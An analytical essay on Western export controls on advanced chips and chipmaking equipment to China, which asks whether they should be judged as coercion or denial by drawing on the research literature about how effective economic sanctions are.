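# Coercion and Denial as Standards for Judging Technology Export Controls

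## The chip controls and the dispute over whether they work

An export control is a rule that forbids selling listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a license to do so. The United States and the Netherlands since 2019, and Japan since 2023, have used such rules to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The rules now cover the processors companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the fast memory beside those processors, and much of the equipment in a modern chip factory.

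Some of the disagreement over whether the chip controls work comes from judging the same situation by two standards. People who expect economic pressure to change a government's mind see failure, because China has made no known change to its military, industrial or technology policy in return for relief from the controls. But no Chinese firm is known to commercially produce the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so people who expect the pressure to hold a rival back see success.

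Both readings need some qualification. Beijing does bargain over export controls. In November 2025 Washington suspended a rule that had widened its restrictions on Chinese firms, and China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. But China was lifting barriers it had put up itself since 2023. A year later the two governments extended their suspensions together, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). No Chinese firm made the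 machines before the controls either, so their absence today doesn't show whether the controls worked or made no difference.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches called transistors, and an advanced chip has tens of billions of them. An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers an enormous number of times, so companies link thousands of these processors together in data centres. Designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right next to the processor because the arithmetic units sit idle unless numbers reach them quickly.

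US regulators rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one generation newer and considerably faster.

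Lithography puts the pattern of the circuit onto the silicon. The machine projects light by way of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating, etches away or adds material where the pattern allows, and begins the next layer. A modern chip needs dozens of them. A standard relation in optics sets the finest pattern that a single exposure can print:

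smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k₁ depends on the manufacturing process but cannot fall below 0.25.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A film of water between the lens and the wafer, which gives "immersion" DUV its name, raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The resolution limit is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with a numerical aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres. EUV machines are much harder to engineer. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It generates the light by firing a laser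 at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second.

A factory without EUV can still print patterns finer than 36 nanometres by splitting one layer across several DUV exposures, each slightly offset from the last. This takes more steps and more machine time, and causes more defects. *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reportedly used this method to produce the "7-nanometre" chip in a 2023 Huawei phone. Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of manufacturing and need not match the size of any part of the chip. The same assessment concluded that the lack of EUV should, in principle, keep China from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations. The block on EUV therefore limits what Chinese factories can make but does not set a fixed limit, and much of the current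 dispute is about the older DUV machines.

Some necessary inputs are hard to replace and come from only a handful of firms. These inputs are called chokepoints.

| Where | Main firms | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD | Designs for AI chips |
| United States | Synopsys, Cadence | Software for designing chips |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers |
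| Netherlands | ASML | All commercial EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon | Machines that coat and develop wafers; some immersion DUV machines |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's |

The United States is strong in almost every part of this chain except lithography, where no American company makes comparable machines, and the manufacture of the most advanced chips. Washington therefore needs either the agreement of other governments or a legal way to act without it.

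### The legal tools

The basic instrument is the licence, which a company must obtain before it ships a controlled item. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides on applications, and the policy it announces for a class of goods matters as much as the licence requirement itself. Under "case-by-case review", an exporter has a real chance of approval, while under a "presumption of denial" the department refuses applications in all but unusual cases.

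The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions to which nobody may ship specified US goods or technology without a licence. The foreign direct product rule also lets the United States require a licence for goods that a foreign firm makes outside the country using certain American technology, software or equipment. Since nearly every advanced chip factory contains American machines, the United States can use the rule to restrict what TSMC sells to Chinese customers. It is the most important extraterritorial control in this field.

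Dutch and Japanese export control laws are narrower than American law. When CSIS compared the systems in 2023, Japan had no equivalent of the US Entity List, and neither country's rules named China as a country of concern. Both governments required licences for particular products without specifying a destination.

### From one machine to a whole industry

The chip controls began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV system to China. In May of that year the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List. In 2020 it also applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which cut off the company's supply of chips from TSMC.

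On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration extended export controls from single firms to China's whole advanced chip sector. It restricted sales of the best AI chips and of the equipment to make advanced chips, and it limited the know-how that American engineers could bring to Chinese factories. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called this a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies of military importance. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for the more capable immersion DUV machines in September 2023.

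The controls then expanded. In October 2023 the Commerce Department revised the performance thresholds for chips and began to require a licence for sales to firms with headquarters in China or another restricted country, even when the chips were going somewhere else. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes this change in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The department added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put AI chips under a worldwide tiered licensing system. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

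Policy since then has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit under the American limits, and about three months later it let them resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, but it suspended the rule six weeks later in the exchange over minerals. A notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The wider trade truce between the two countries expires the same day, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

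The largest formal easing came on January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Qualifying chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait, that it will ship no more than half as much to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. The conditions also require the Chinese buyer to screen who uses the chips, but they do not require the Chinese government to change any policy.

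The easing has affected trade less than the text would suggest. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026, and Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December. This is partly because Beijing has tried to do without American chips to build up its own industry.

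In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls again, because Chinese AI companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, which works out at about 760 H200s. Leading companies train their models on much larger clusters. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,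 Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four days later, according to Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List. Megaspeed is a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Congress may go further than the administration. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes three of them. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.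 Another would make exporters track the location of advanced chips or monitor their inventories abroad. The third, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their own rules, then restrict the sale and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China. The Dutch government has called the act's reach unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). None of the three was law as of December 4.

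### Two standards

The opposite verdicts on this record rest on different tests. Coercion is pressure that one state, the sender, applies to make another, the target, choose a different policy. The sender lifts the pressure if the target does so. Denial is pressure meant to leave the target less able to do something, whatever policy it chooses. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, draws nearly the same line in *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a study of twenty American campaigns. She separates pressure that aims to alter another nation's behaviour from pressure that constrains its capabilities "without an expectation of behavior change".

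The two camps in Washington's current dispute disagree partly about whether tighter controls would hold China back and partly about what the policy should achieve. Rhodium Group describes one camp that wants tighter controls because the United States has limited time to exploit its lead in computing power. That is a claim about denial, and evidence about Chinese capability could in principle settle it. The opposing camp argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to supply itself, which is also a claim about denial. But it adds that selling chips keeps China dependent, which will give Washington leverage. Leverage is useful only if the United States can later use it to influence a Chinese decision, so this part of the case for selling rests on coercion.

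Older controls raise the same difficulty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a Texas National Security Review article on the Western technology embargo against the Soviet bloc, concedes that whether the embargo worked "depends on one's definition of success".

Scholars have doubted for decades that sanctions, restrictions on trade or finance for a political purpose, often change a government's policy. How strong is that evidence, and is it relevant to controls that never depended on a change of policy? Did the governments that wrote the chip controls aim for coercion or denial? If the aim was denial, the test is to compare China's progress with the counterfactual, what it would have achieved without the controls, which nobody can observe directly. The aim also affects companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Coercion could end in a settlement that lets them sell freely again, whereas denial may require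 them to give up Chinese customers for as long as the rivalry lasts.

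## Coercion, and how often sanctions change a government's policy

In 1989 India partly closed its border with Nepal after Nepal had bought anti-aircraft guns from China. The closure had all the elements of coercion. India demanded that Nepal stop buying Chinese weapons. The closure harmed Nepal, which is landlocked, and India could end that harm by reopening the border. The government in Kathmandu could choose whether to comply. Pape (1997) recounts in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that thirteen months later the king of Nepal gave up power to a new government, which agreed to consult India on defence.

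Pressure is coercion only if it has all of these parts. The target gains nothing by yielding if the sender will keep the sanctions in place regardless. The target has no choice to make if the sender's army takes what the sender wants. The target also cannot comply with a demand it has not heard.

### When a target gives in

A government that weighs its options will concede when

C > V + R

C is the cost the target government expects from the sanctions if it holds out, V is the value it places on the disputed policy, and R is the harm from being seen to yield. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) put nearly the same condition in words in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the third edition of the best-known study of sanctions. They write that the target must lose more by defiance than it thinks it would lose by compliance. They add that it is hard to predict both losses and how the target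 will weigh them.

The choice between defying sanctions and yielding to them can be close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a weapons programme at $6 billion. Abandoning it under pressure would cost another $2 billion, because supporters would desert the government and other countries would expect it to give way again. A neighbour threatens sanctions that would cost $2.5 billion a year, and the government expects them to last four years. Defiance would then cost $10 billion and yielding $8 billion, so the government gives in.

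If the government finds other suppliers and cuts the annual loss to $1.5 billion, defiance costs only $6 billion, and it holds out. Even if the expected loss stays at $10 billion, the government holds out if it sees a 30 percent chance that the neighbour will keep the sanctions in place after it yields, because yielding then saves an expected $7 billion and still costs $8 billion. If sanctions have only been threatened and the government sees an even chance that the neighbour will impose them, ignoring the threat has an expected cost of $5 billion, and the government waits. If the neighbour then imposes them, the expected cost rises to $10 billion and the government concedes. Losses it has already suffered don't affect the decision, since yielding cannot recover them.

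Senders find these quantities hard to judge from outside. What matters is the cost to the people who make the decision, and they can often shift it to others. Under the sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia that began in 1965, black incomes fell while white living standards rose, according to Pape. Targets also adapt in ways nobody planned for. Britain depended more on imported food in each successive war from Napoleon to Hitler, but its ability to cope with shortages grew faster than its dependence, and the blockades failed.

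A ruler can place an almost unlimited value on the disputed policy. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that an autocrat has little reason to accept a demand for democracy if losing power means losing wealth and perhaps life. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the extreme case. By Pape's figures, the sanctions that followed its invasion of Kuwait cut its national product by 48 percent for over five years, and Iraq did not give in.

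How much a target government loses by being seen to yield depends on what it expects to happen next. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, built a game-theoretic model in which both sides consider future conflicts as well as the immediate economic loss. A government that expects many more disputes with the sender has good reason to resist, because a concession now would weaken its position in later ones. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it loses less by giving way on a single issue.

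### Forty successes, or five

In the 1960s and 1970s most scholars thought that sanctions were a poor substitute for force. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, researchers at the Institute for International Economics in Washington, changed many minds with a database first published as a book in 1985. The first edition counted 39 successes in 103 cases, which works out to 38 percent, though the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness* give the rate as 36 percent. The second edition, from 1990, counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Its published rate is 34 percent because the totals include five of the cases, one of them a success, twice.

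Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored every case from 1 to 4 on two scales, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both scales. In the third edition, South Africa gets a 4 for the result, because it ended apartheid, and a 3 for the sanctions' contribution, so its product of 12 counts as a success. Haiti also gets a 4 for the result, because the military ruler Raul Cédras lost power. But the sanctions set off a flight of desperate migrants, so their contribution gets a 1 and the case counts as a failure.

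These scores are judgements, which the researchers based largely on what earlier scholars had written about each case. A contribution of 3 was labelled "modest" in the second edition and "substantial" on the third edition's scale, but the third edition's concluding chapter still describes a score of 9 as a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal. Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, called the evidence behind the scores limited, often selective and mostly second-hand. Jentleson also noticed that believers and sceptics cite the same 34 percent. Believers find it higher than they had been told to expect, while sceptics either doubt the number or question whether it is impressive.

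Pape re-examined the 40 successes using a stricter test. The target must have conceded a significant part of the demand, it must have done so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession can be more credible. Most of the disagreement comes from this last requirement. If a government gave in long after the sanctions began but shortly after a military threat, Pape credits the military threat unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time. If the two kinds of pressure came within days of each other and the leaders left no such statement, Pape calls the case indeterminate.

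| Pape's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Military victory decided it | 6 | India conquered Hyderabad in 1948; Britain retook the Falklands in 1982 |
| A threat of superior force decided it | 7 | Greece, 1925; Rhodesia, where guerrillas wore down the government |
| A foreign-backed coup or assassination decided it | 5 | Iran, Brazil, Chile |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo of 1973; Poland after 1981 |
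| The dispute was commercial | 6 | Mexico's expropriation of foreign property in 1938 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | The Netherlands, 1948; Lesotho, 1982 |
| Success | 5 | Nepal, 1989; South Korea, 1975 |

Force thus accounts for 18 of the 40. Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. Greece withdrew from Bulgaria in 1925 after the League of Nations had rejected economic sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration, so there were no sanctions to credit. Others are more debatable. The database lists the British and French withdrawal from Egypt in 1956 as a success for American economic pressure. Pape credits a Soviet nuclear threat, citing evidence that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general nuclear war. But American pressure on the pound is the more familiar explanation, and it may have been enough by itself.

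The five remaining successes are mostly small. Besides the Nepalese case, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and South Korea gave up a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Pape has doubts even about some of these, because there is no evidence that the Soviet Union or El Salvador had intended to act otherwise, and Nepal's king fell mainly because of a domestic movement for democracy.

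Five successes in 115 cases would be 4 percent. Pape also cut the total to 85 by removing trade disputes, strategic embargoes, duplicates and wartime disruption, which belongs to economic warfare and has a different purpose. This gives 6 percent, or 9 percent with the indeterminate cases. (The five duplicates seem to have been outside the 115 already, but with 90 cases the rate still rounds to 6 percent.)

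Pape's recount could only lower the number of successes, because he re-examined the cases that the database lists as successes and did not look for successes among those it lists as failures. Jentleson considers counting successes as failures the bigger problem. Sanctions may have done their part in a campaign that failed because of another policy, or they may have failed because the sender applied them badly. Neither would show that sanctions themselves were useless.

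Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had mistaken the purpose of the study, which was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape (1998) responded by defending the original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition supports Elliott on what the study measured, since it states that sanctions need not have determined the outcome for a case to count as a success.

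The Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. In the late 1940s the United States threatened to stop the Netherlands' Marshall Plan aid, and at about the same time the Dutch concluded that they could not defeat the Indonesian rebels. Pape judges that either pressure would probably have been sufficient. It is reasonable to say that the American threat contributed, but we can only guess whether it would have worked without the rebellion, and Pape sensibly declines to score the case.

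Pape asks what sanctions can achieve alone, which is what a government needs to know if it hopes to use them to avoid a war. A government that will use diplomacy, covert action and soldiers anyway needs to know whether sanctions will help. Pape's question is closer to the chip controls, since nobody is threatening to attack China over its semiconductor policy.

The third edition kept the same scoring method, so it did not settle the matter. It covers 174 case studies from 1914 to 2000. Hufbauer and colleagues split campaigns that had several targets, goals or phases, which gives 204 observations. They count 70 of these as successes, again a rate of 34 percent.

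### Threats that never become sanctions

Both of these counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that a sender imposed, so they may miss much of the coercion that succeeds. In the invented example above, a government that fully believed its neighbour's threat gave in before losing any money. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this should be the normal pattern, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions does better to concede early. If so, the sanctions that are imposed fall disproportionately on targets that had already decided to hold out, and a success rate based on those cases makes coercion look weaker than it is, a problem statisticians call a selection effect.

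If both sides could foresee everything, the target would yield before the sender imposed sanctions that were going to work, and the sender would have no coercive reason to impose sanctions that were going to fail. Concessions after sanctions begin must therefore come from a misjudgement or a change of circumstances. The target may have thought the sender was bluffing, for example, or suffered worse losses than it expected.

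Testing this requires data on threats. In *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) searched newspapers and news archives and found 1,412 cases in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The outcome is known for 1,024 of the cases. The other 388 were still going on or had an unclear outcome, and analysts can either count them as failures or leave them out.

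| What counts as success | Successes | Unknown outcomes count as failures | Unknown outcomes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender did better than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same cases give a rate of 27 percent or 56 percent, depending on two decisions about how to count. The more generous definition may be reasonable, since governments often ask for more than they expect and a negotiated settlement can give the sender most of what it wanted. But the sender may instead have made the larger concessions. To allow for this, coders scored how far each side achieved its aims on a ten-point scale, as shown in the last row of the table. Different coders gave quite different scores to the same case, though they generally agreed on which side had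 come out ahead.

Threats succeeded somewhat more often than imposed sanctions in these data. With settlements counted as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, 262 of the 567 cases that stopped at a threat succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which sanctions were imposed (37 percent). Drezner expected a difference in this direction, but under his theory most successes should come at the threat stage, and only 45 percent did. Either targets often misjudge senders, or many successful threats go unreported in newspapers.

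The second possibility is real, because a government may drop a plan after a private warning or without any warning at all. But counting every such case as a success would make threats look almost infallible, since American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon, and most countries do neither. Morgan and colleagues therefore include a country under such a law only if it breaks the rules, and otherwise require an explicit threat. This rule is sensible, but it makes the measured success of threats depend on what researchers count as a threat.

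These rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones mainly because they cover different kinds of disputes. In 48 percent of the 1,412 cases, the only issue was trade, as when one country threatens tariffs unless another changes its commercial practices. Hufbauer and his co-authors tried to exclude ordinary trade disputes, and Pape removed more of them. A government may well give up a subsidy under a threat that would not persuade it to give up a weapon. The evidence for Drezner's argument has the same limitation, because he tested it on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals.

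From 2000 to 2005 there were 186 cases about other matters, and 71 of them came from a single campaign in which the United States threatened to sanction countries that had joined the International Criminal Court unless they signed treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Whether researchers count these as 71 cases or one will change the trends they report, and quite possibly the success rates.

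Another selection effect arises because governments depend on private firms to carry out sanctions. *Sanctions Effectiveness* summarises a theory by Bapat and Kwon that sanctions work badly when the two countries trade very little, because the sender has no leverage, and when they trade a great deal, because firms have too much to lose and are unlikely to comply. A target in either position knows this and refuses to concede, so senders mostly impose sanctions when sanctions are least likely to work.

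Successful threats show that the power to impose sanctions is worth having, which matters to a government choosing its next move, but they are of little help to a sender whose sanctions are already in force. To judge whether existing restrictions will bring a concession, a government should look at the success rate for sanctions already imposed. The chip controls passed the threat stage years ago, although the proposals now before Congress could still serve as new threats.

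### What holds up when the definition changes

The success rates in these studies range from 4 to 56 percent. Only the highest is above half, and it depends on including threats and trade disputes, treating every negotiated settlement as a success and ignoring cases with no known outcome. It is therefore fairly safe to say that sanctions usually fail to change a government's policy, though they sometimes succeed, even by Pape's count.

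All of the counts are also getting old. Morgan and colleagues planned to continue to 2010 but stopped at 2005 because the records of recent cases were incomplete and many of the disputes had not ended. None of the data covers the sanctions on Russia since 2022 or the chip controls. Researchers who included them would also have to decide how to count unresolved cases, a choice that moved the rate by 15 percentage points in the older data.

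Researchers have had more success in finding which factors are associated with concessions. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 factors proposed in earlier studies, using 842 cases from 1971 to 2000 in an earlier version of the threat data. It ran a regression with every possible combination of the factors, 262,143 in all, to find relationships that hold regardless of which other factors are included. Two factors met this test for both threats and imposed sanctions. Success was more likely when the sanctions were very costly to the target and when the sender worked through an international institution. These main results also held when settlements were not counted as successes.

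The finding about cost fits the condition for concession. Hufbauer and colleagues found something similar. Excluding Iraq, targets lost an average of 3.3 percent of their national product in the successful cases and 1.6 percent in the failures. Pape disagrees here too. He found no statistically significant relationship in the recounted data between the target's loss and the outcome, and none of the six targets that lost more than 5.2 percent of their product gave in to sanctions. But the data included only five successes, so Pape's test could easily miss a real effect. The safest reading is that higher costs improve the odds of a concession but, as Iraq demonstrated, no level of cost guarantees one.

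In the full data to 2005, the target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of multilateral efforts and 31 percent of unilateral ones. But when Bapat and colleagues separated the number of senders from the role of an institution, having several senders made no consistent difference. Sanctions backed by an institution may do better because the institution keeps members enforcing them, or because it makes the demand look more legitimate. Institutions may also take up easier cases, which regressions of this sort cannot rule out.

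Friendly relations are a less certain advantage. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where the sender and target had cordial relations, 33 percent where relations were neutral and 19 percent where they were hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved military force or the threat of it. These figures fit Drezner's argument about future conflict very well. Yet in the regressions neither an alliance nor a long-standing rivalry had a consistent effect, so the pattern may partly result from the choice of cases or from other differences between friends and enemies.

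Sanctions seem less likely to work the longer they last. In the eight cases that Pape counts as successes or as indeterminate, the target gave way after an average of 14 months. In the 18 cases settled by force, the average was 30 months. Part of this difference is automatic, because sanctions stop when they succeed and otherwise continue. But a target also has more substitutes after a few years than at the start, which makes it easier to keep refusing. The American controls on China's whole advanced chip sector are now more than four years old.

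The type of restriction also matters, and the record is discouraging for coercion through export controls. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 25 percent of the cases that used only trade restrictions, 36 percent of those that used only financial ones, and 40 percent of those that combined financial sanctions with limits on both exports and imports. They suggest this may be because an export ban makes goods scarce and raises their price, which gives smugglers more to gain by evading it, while a bank that lends to a sanctioned country has to wait for its money and may never get it back. Bapat and colleagues likewise found that sanctions efforts tended to succeed less often when they included export restrictions, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of their regressions and disappeared when they looked at imposed sanctions alone.

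## Denial, and how it differs from coercion

Denial reduces what the target can do, whether or not the target consents. A government that can neither buy a machine nor make its own is less capable even if it has not changed its mind. It may smuggle the machine in or design a substitute, but unlike a target of coercion, it has not been offered a bargain to accept or refuse.

The idea comes from military strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling contrasted brute force with the power to hurt. Troops can seize a hill if they are stronger than the troops who hold it, but a general who shells a city to make it surrender needs someone inside to decide to surrender. The general must know what the defenders fear, tell them what to do, and convince them that the shelling will stop if they do it. Brute force requires none of this,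 and Schelling remarked that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. His list of things a country can do by force alone includes denying access, which an export control also does, though without violence.

Schelling used jails to explain how the purpose of a measure changes the test of its success. A jail meant to keep criminals off the streets does better the more of them it holds, while one meant to deter people from crime does better the fewer it has to hold.

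Denial, like brute force, can only achieve what requires no collaboration from the victim. It can leave a country without a machine, but it cannot make that country sign a treaty. Denial does, however, require collaboration from everyone else who could sell the machine.

### Weakening an economy, or withholding a few goods

Pape classifies economic pressure by its purpose, so he left strategic embargoes and wartime disruption out of his count of sanctions. He distinguishes three strategies and gives a measure of pressure for each.

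| Strategy | What the sender wants | Measure of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions | A change in political behaviour, such as respect for human rights | National product the target loses over time |
| Trade war | Better terms of trade, such as protection for the sender's copyrights | Change in the price the target receives or pays |
| Economic warfare | A weaker economy, and so a weaker military | Change in military production |

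Pape reserves the term "economic sanctions" for the coercive strategy. Kilcrease uses "sanction" for any economic measure that applies political pressure, so the same export ban can count as a sanction in one study but not in another.

The measures describe how severe the pressure is, but a coercer also needs that pressure to produce a concession. Sanctions can therefore cost the target a great deal and still fail, as they did against Iraq. In economic warfare, the severity of the pressure is close to a measure of success. If the target builds 700 tanks when it would otherwise have built 1,000, the sender already has much of what it wanted.

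But the reduction in the target's military strength also has to be large enough to justify what the sender gives up, including any of its own strength. Schelling described the aim of economic warfare this way in 1958, as AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* recounts. If a ban hurts the sender's arms industry more than the target's, it leaves the sender worse off even though it denies the target something.

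David Baldwin, another scholar of economic pressure, set a much lower standard. He argued that a sender has at least partly succeeded if it harms the target for refusing its demands. Pape objects that no policy could fail by this standard. Treating a strict ban as a success in itself makes the same mistake about denial. A ban doesn't deny the target anything if the target has another supplier or no use for the goods.

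In Pape's scheme, a strategic embargo is a special case of economic warfare. The sender withholds specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in the target's forces, and leaves the rest of the economy alone. For the comparison, Pape cites Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of Western controls on technology for the Soviet Union. The Western states and Japan coordinated those controls from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (1991), Førland stresses that these states intended the embargo only to weaken Soviet military capabilities, never to coerce Soviet leaders.

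A strategic embargo is hard to keep from growing into general economic warfare. Førland explains that a good is strategic if a country needs it for its strategy and is relatively inefficient at making it. Suppose a country needs 100 workers to make a machine tool but can import one in exchange for timber that 20 workers cut. Each import frees 80 workers, some of whom can build tanks, even if the machine tool is used only to make bicycles. By this reasoning, almost any import helps an army. In both world wars, attempts to control strategic goods ended in an embargo on nearly everything.

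CoCom's controls widened too, though less far. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how American officials moved in the 1970s from controlling finished products to controlling the know-how behind them, which has both civilian and military uses. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, even favoured controls on computers for commercial use, on the grounds that using them would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology.

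In *Compound Containment*, Dong Jung Kim (2022) drops Mastanduno's distinction. Kim studies when a dominant power adds economic restrictions to its military containment of a rising rival, and argues that all major trade adds to the rival's material capacity, even trade in ordinary goods. The dominant power will restrict that trade only if doing so would hurt the rival more than itself, which depends on whether each side can find other trading partners. In Kim's cases, the United States restricted trade with Japan from 1939 to 1941 and with the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1950, while Britain largely left its trade with Germany alone before the First World War.

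Kim is probably right about the economics, but the distinction is worth keeping because one policy can succeed where the other fails. A strategic embargo might keep a country from building quiet submarines while its economy doubles in size, which would be a failure for economic warfare. And a sender that cannot do much damage to a large economy may still control a chokepoint, where the target has nowhere else to buy.

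### Other meanings of the word

Writers on strategy and officials who handle export licences use "denial" in several senses. Suppose a government wants twenty submarines to seize an island and needs foreign engines for them. If suppliers refuse to sell the engines and the government ends up with only four submarines, the suppliers have achieved plain denial, even if the government wants the island as much as ever.

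In coercion by denial, the government also looks at its four submarines, concludes that the invasion would fail, and drops its claim to the island. Pape thinks that if economic warfare coerces at all, it does so by persuading the target that its weaker forces can't achieve some of its objectives.

The condition for concession can be adapted to this case. Let q be the probability that the government will get what it wants if it persists. It gives up when

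C > qV + R

where C is now the whole cost of persisting, V is the value of the aim and R is the harm from being seen to yield. Say the government values the island at $6 billion, would lose $2 billion by visibly backing down, and would have to spend $3 billion to continue. With twenty submarines and certain success, it continues, because $3 billion is less than $8 billion. With four submarines and a 10 percent chance, the right-hand side falls to $2.6 billion and the government gives up. The cost of continuing has stayed the same. Much of that cost is the government's own military spending, which it saves by stopping, so it may give up even if the suppliers promise nothing in return.

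The term "deterrence by denial" comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder's work around 1960. It means discouraging an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed. The island's owner could do this with mines and missiles, without economic pressure.

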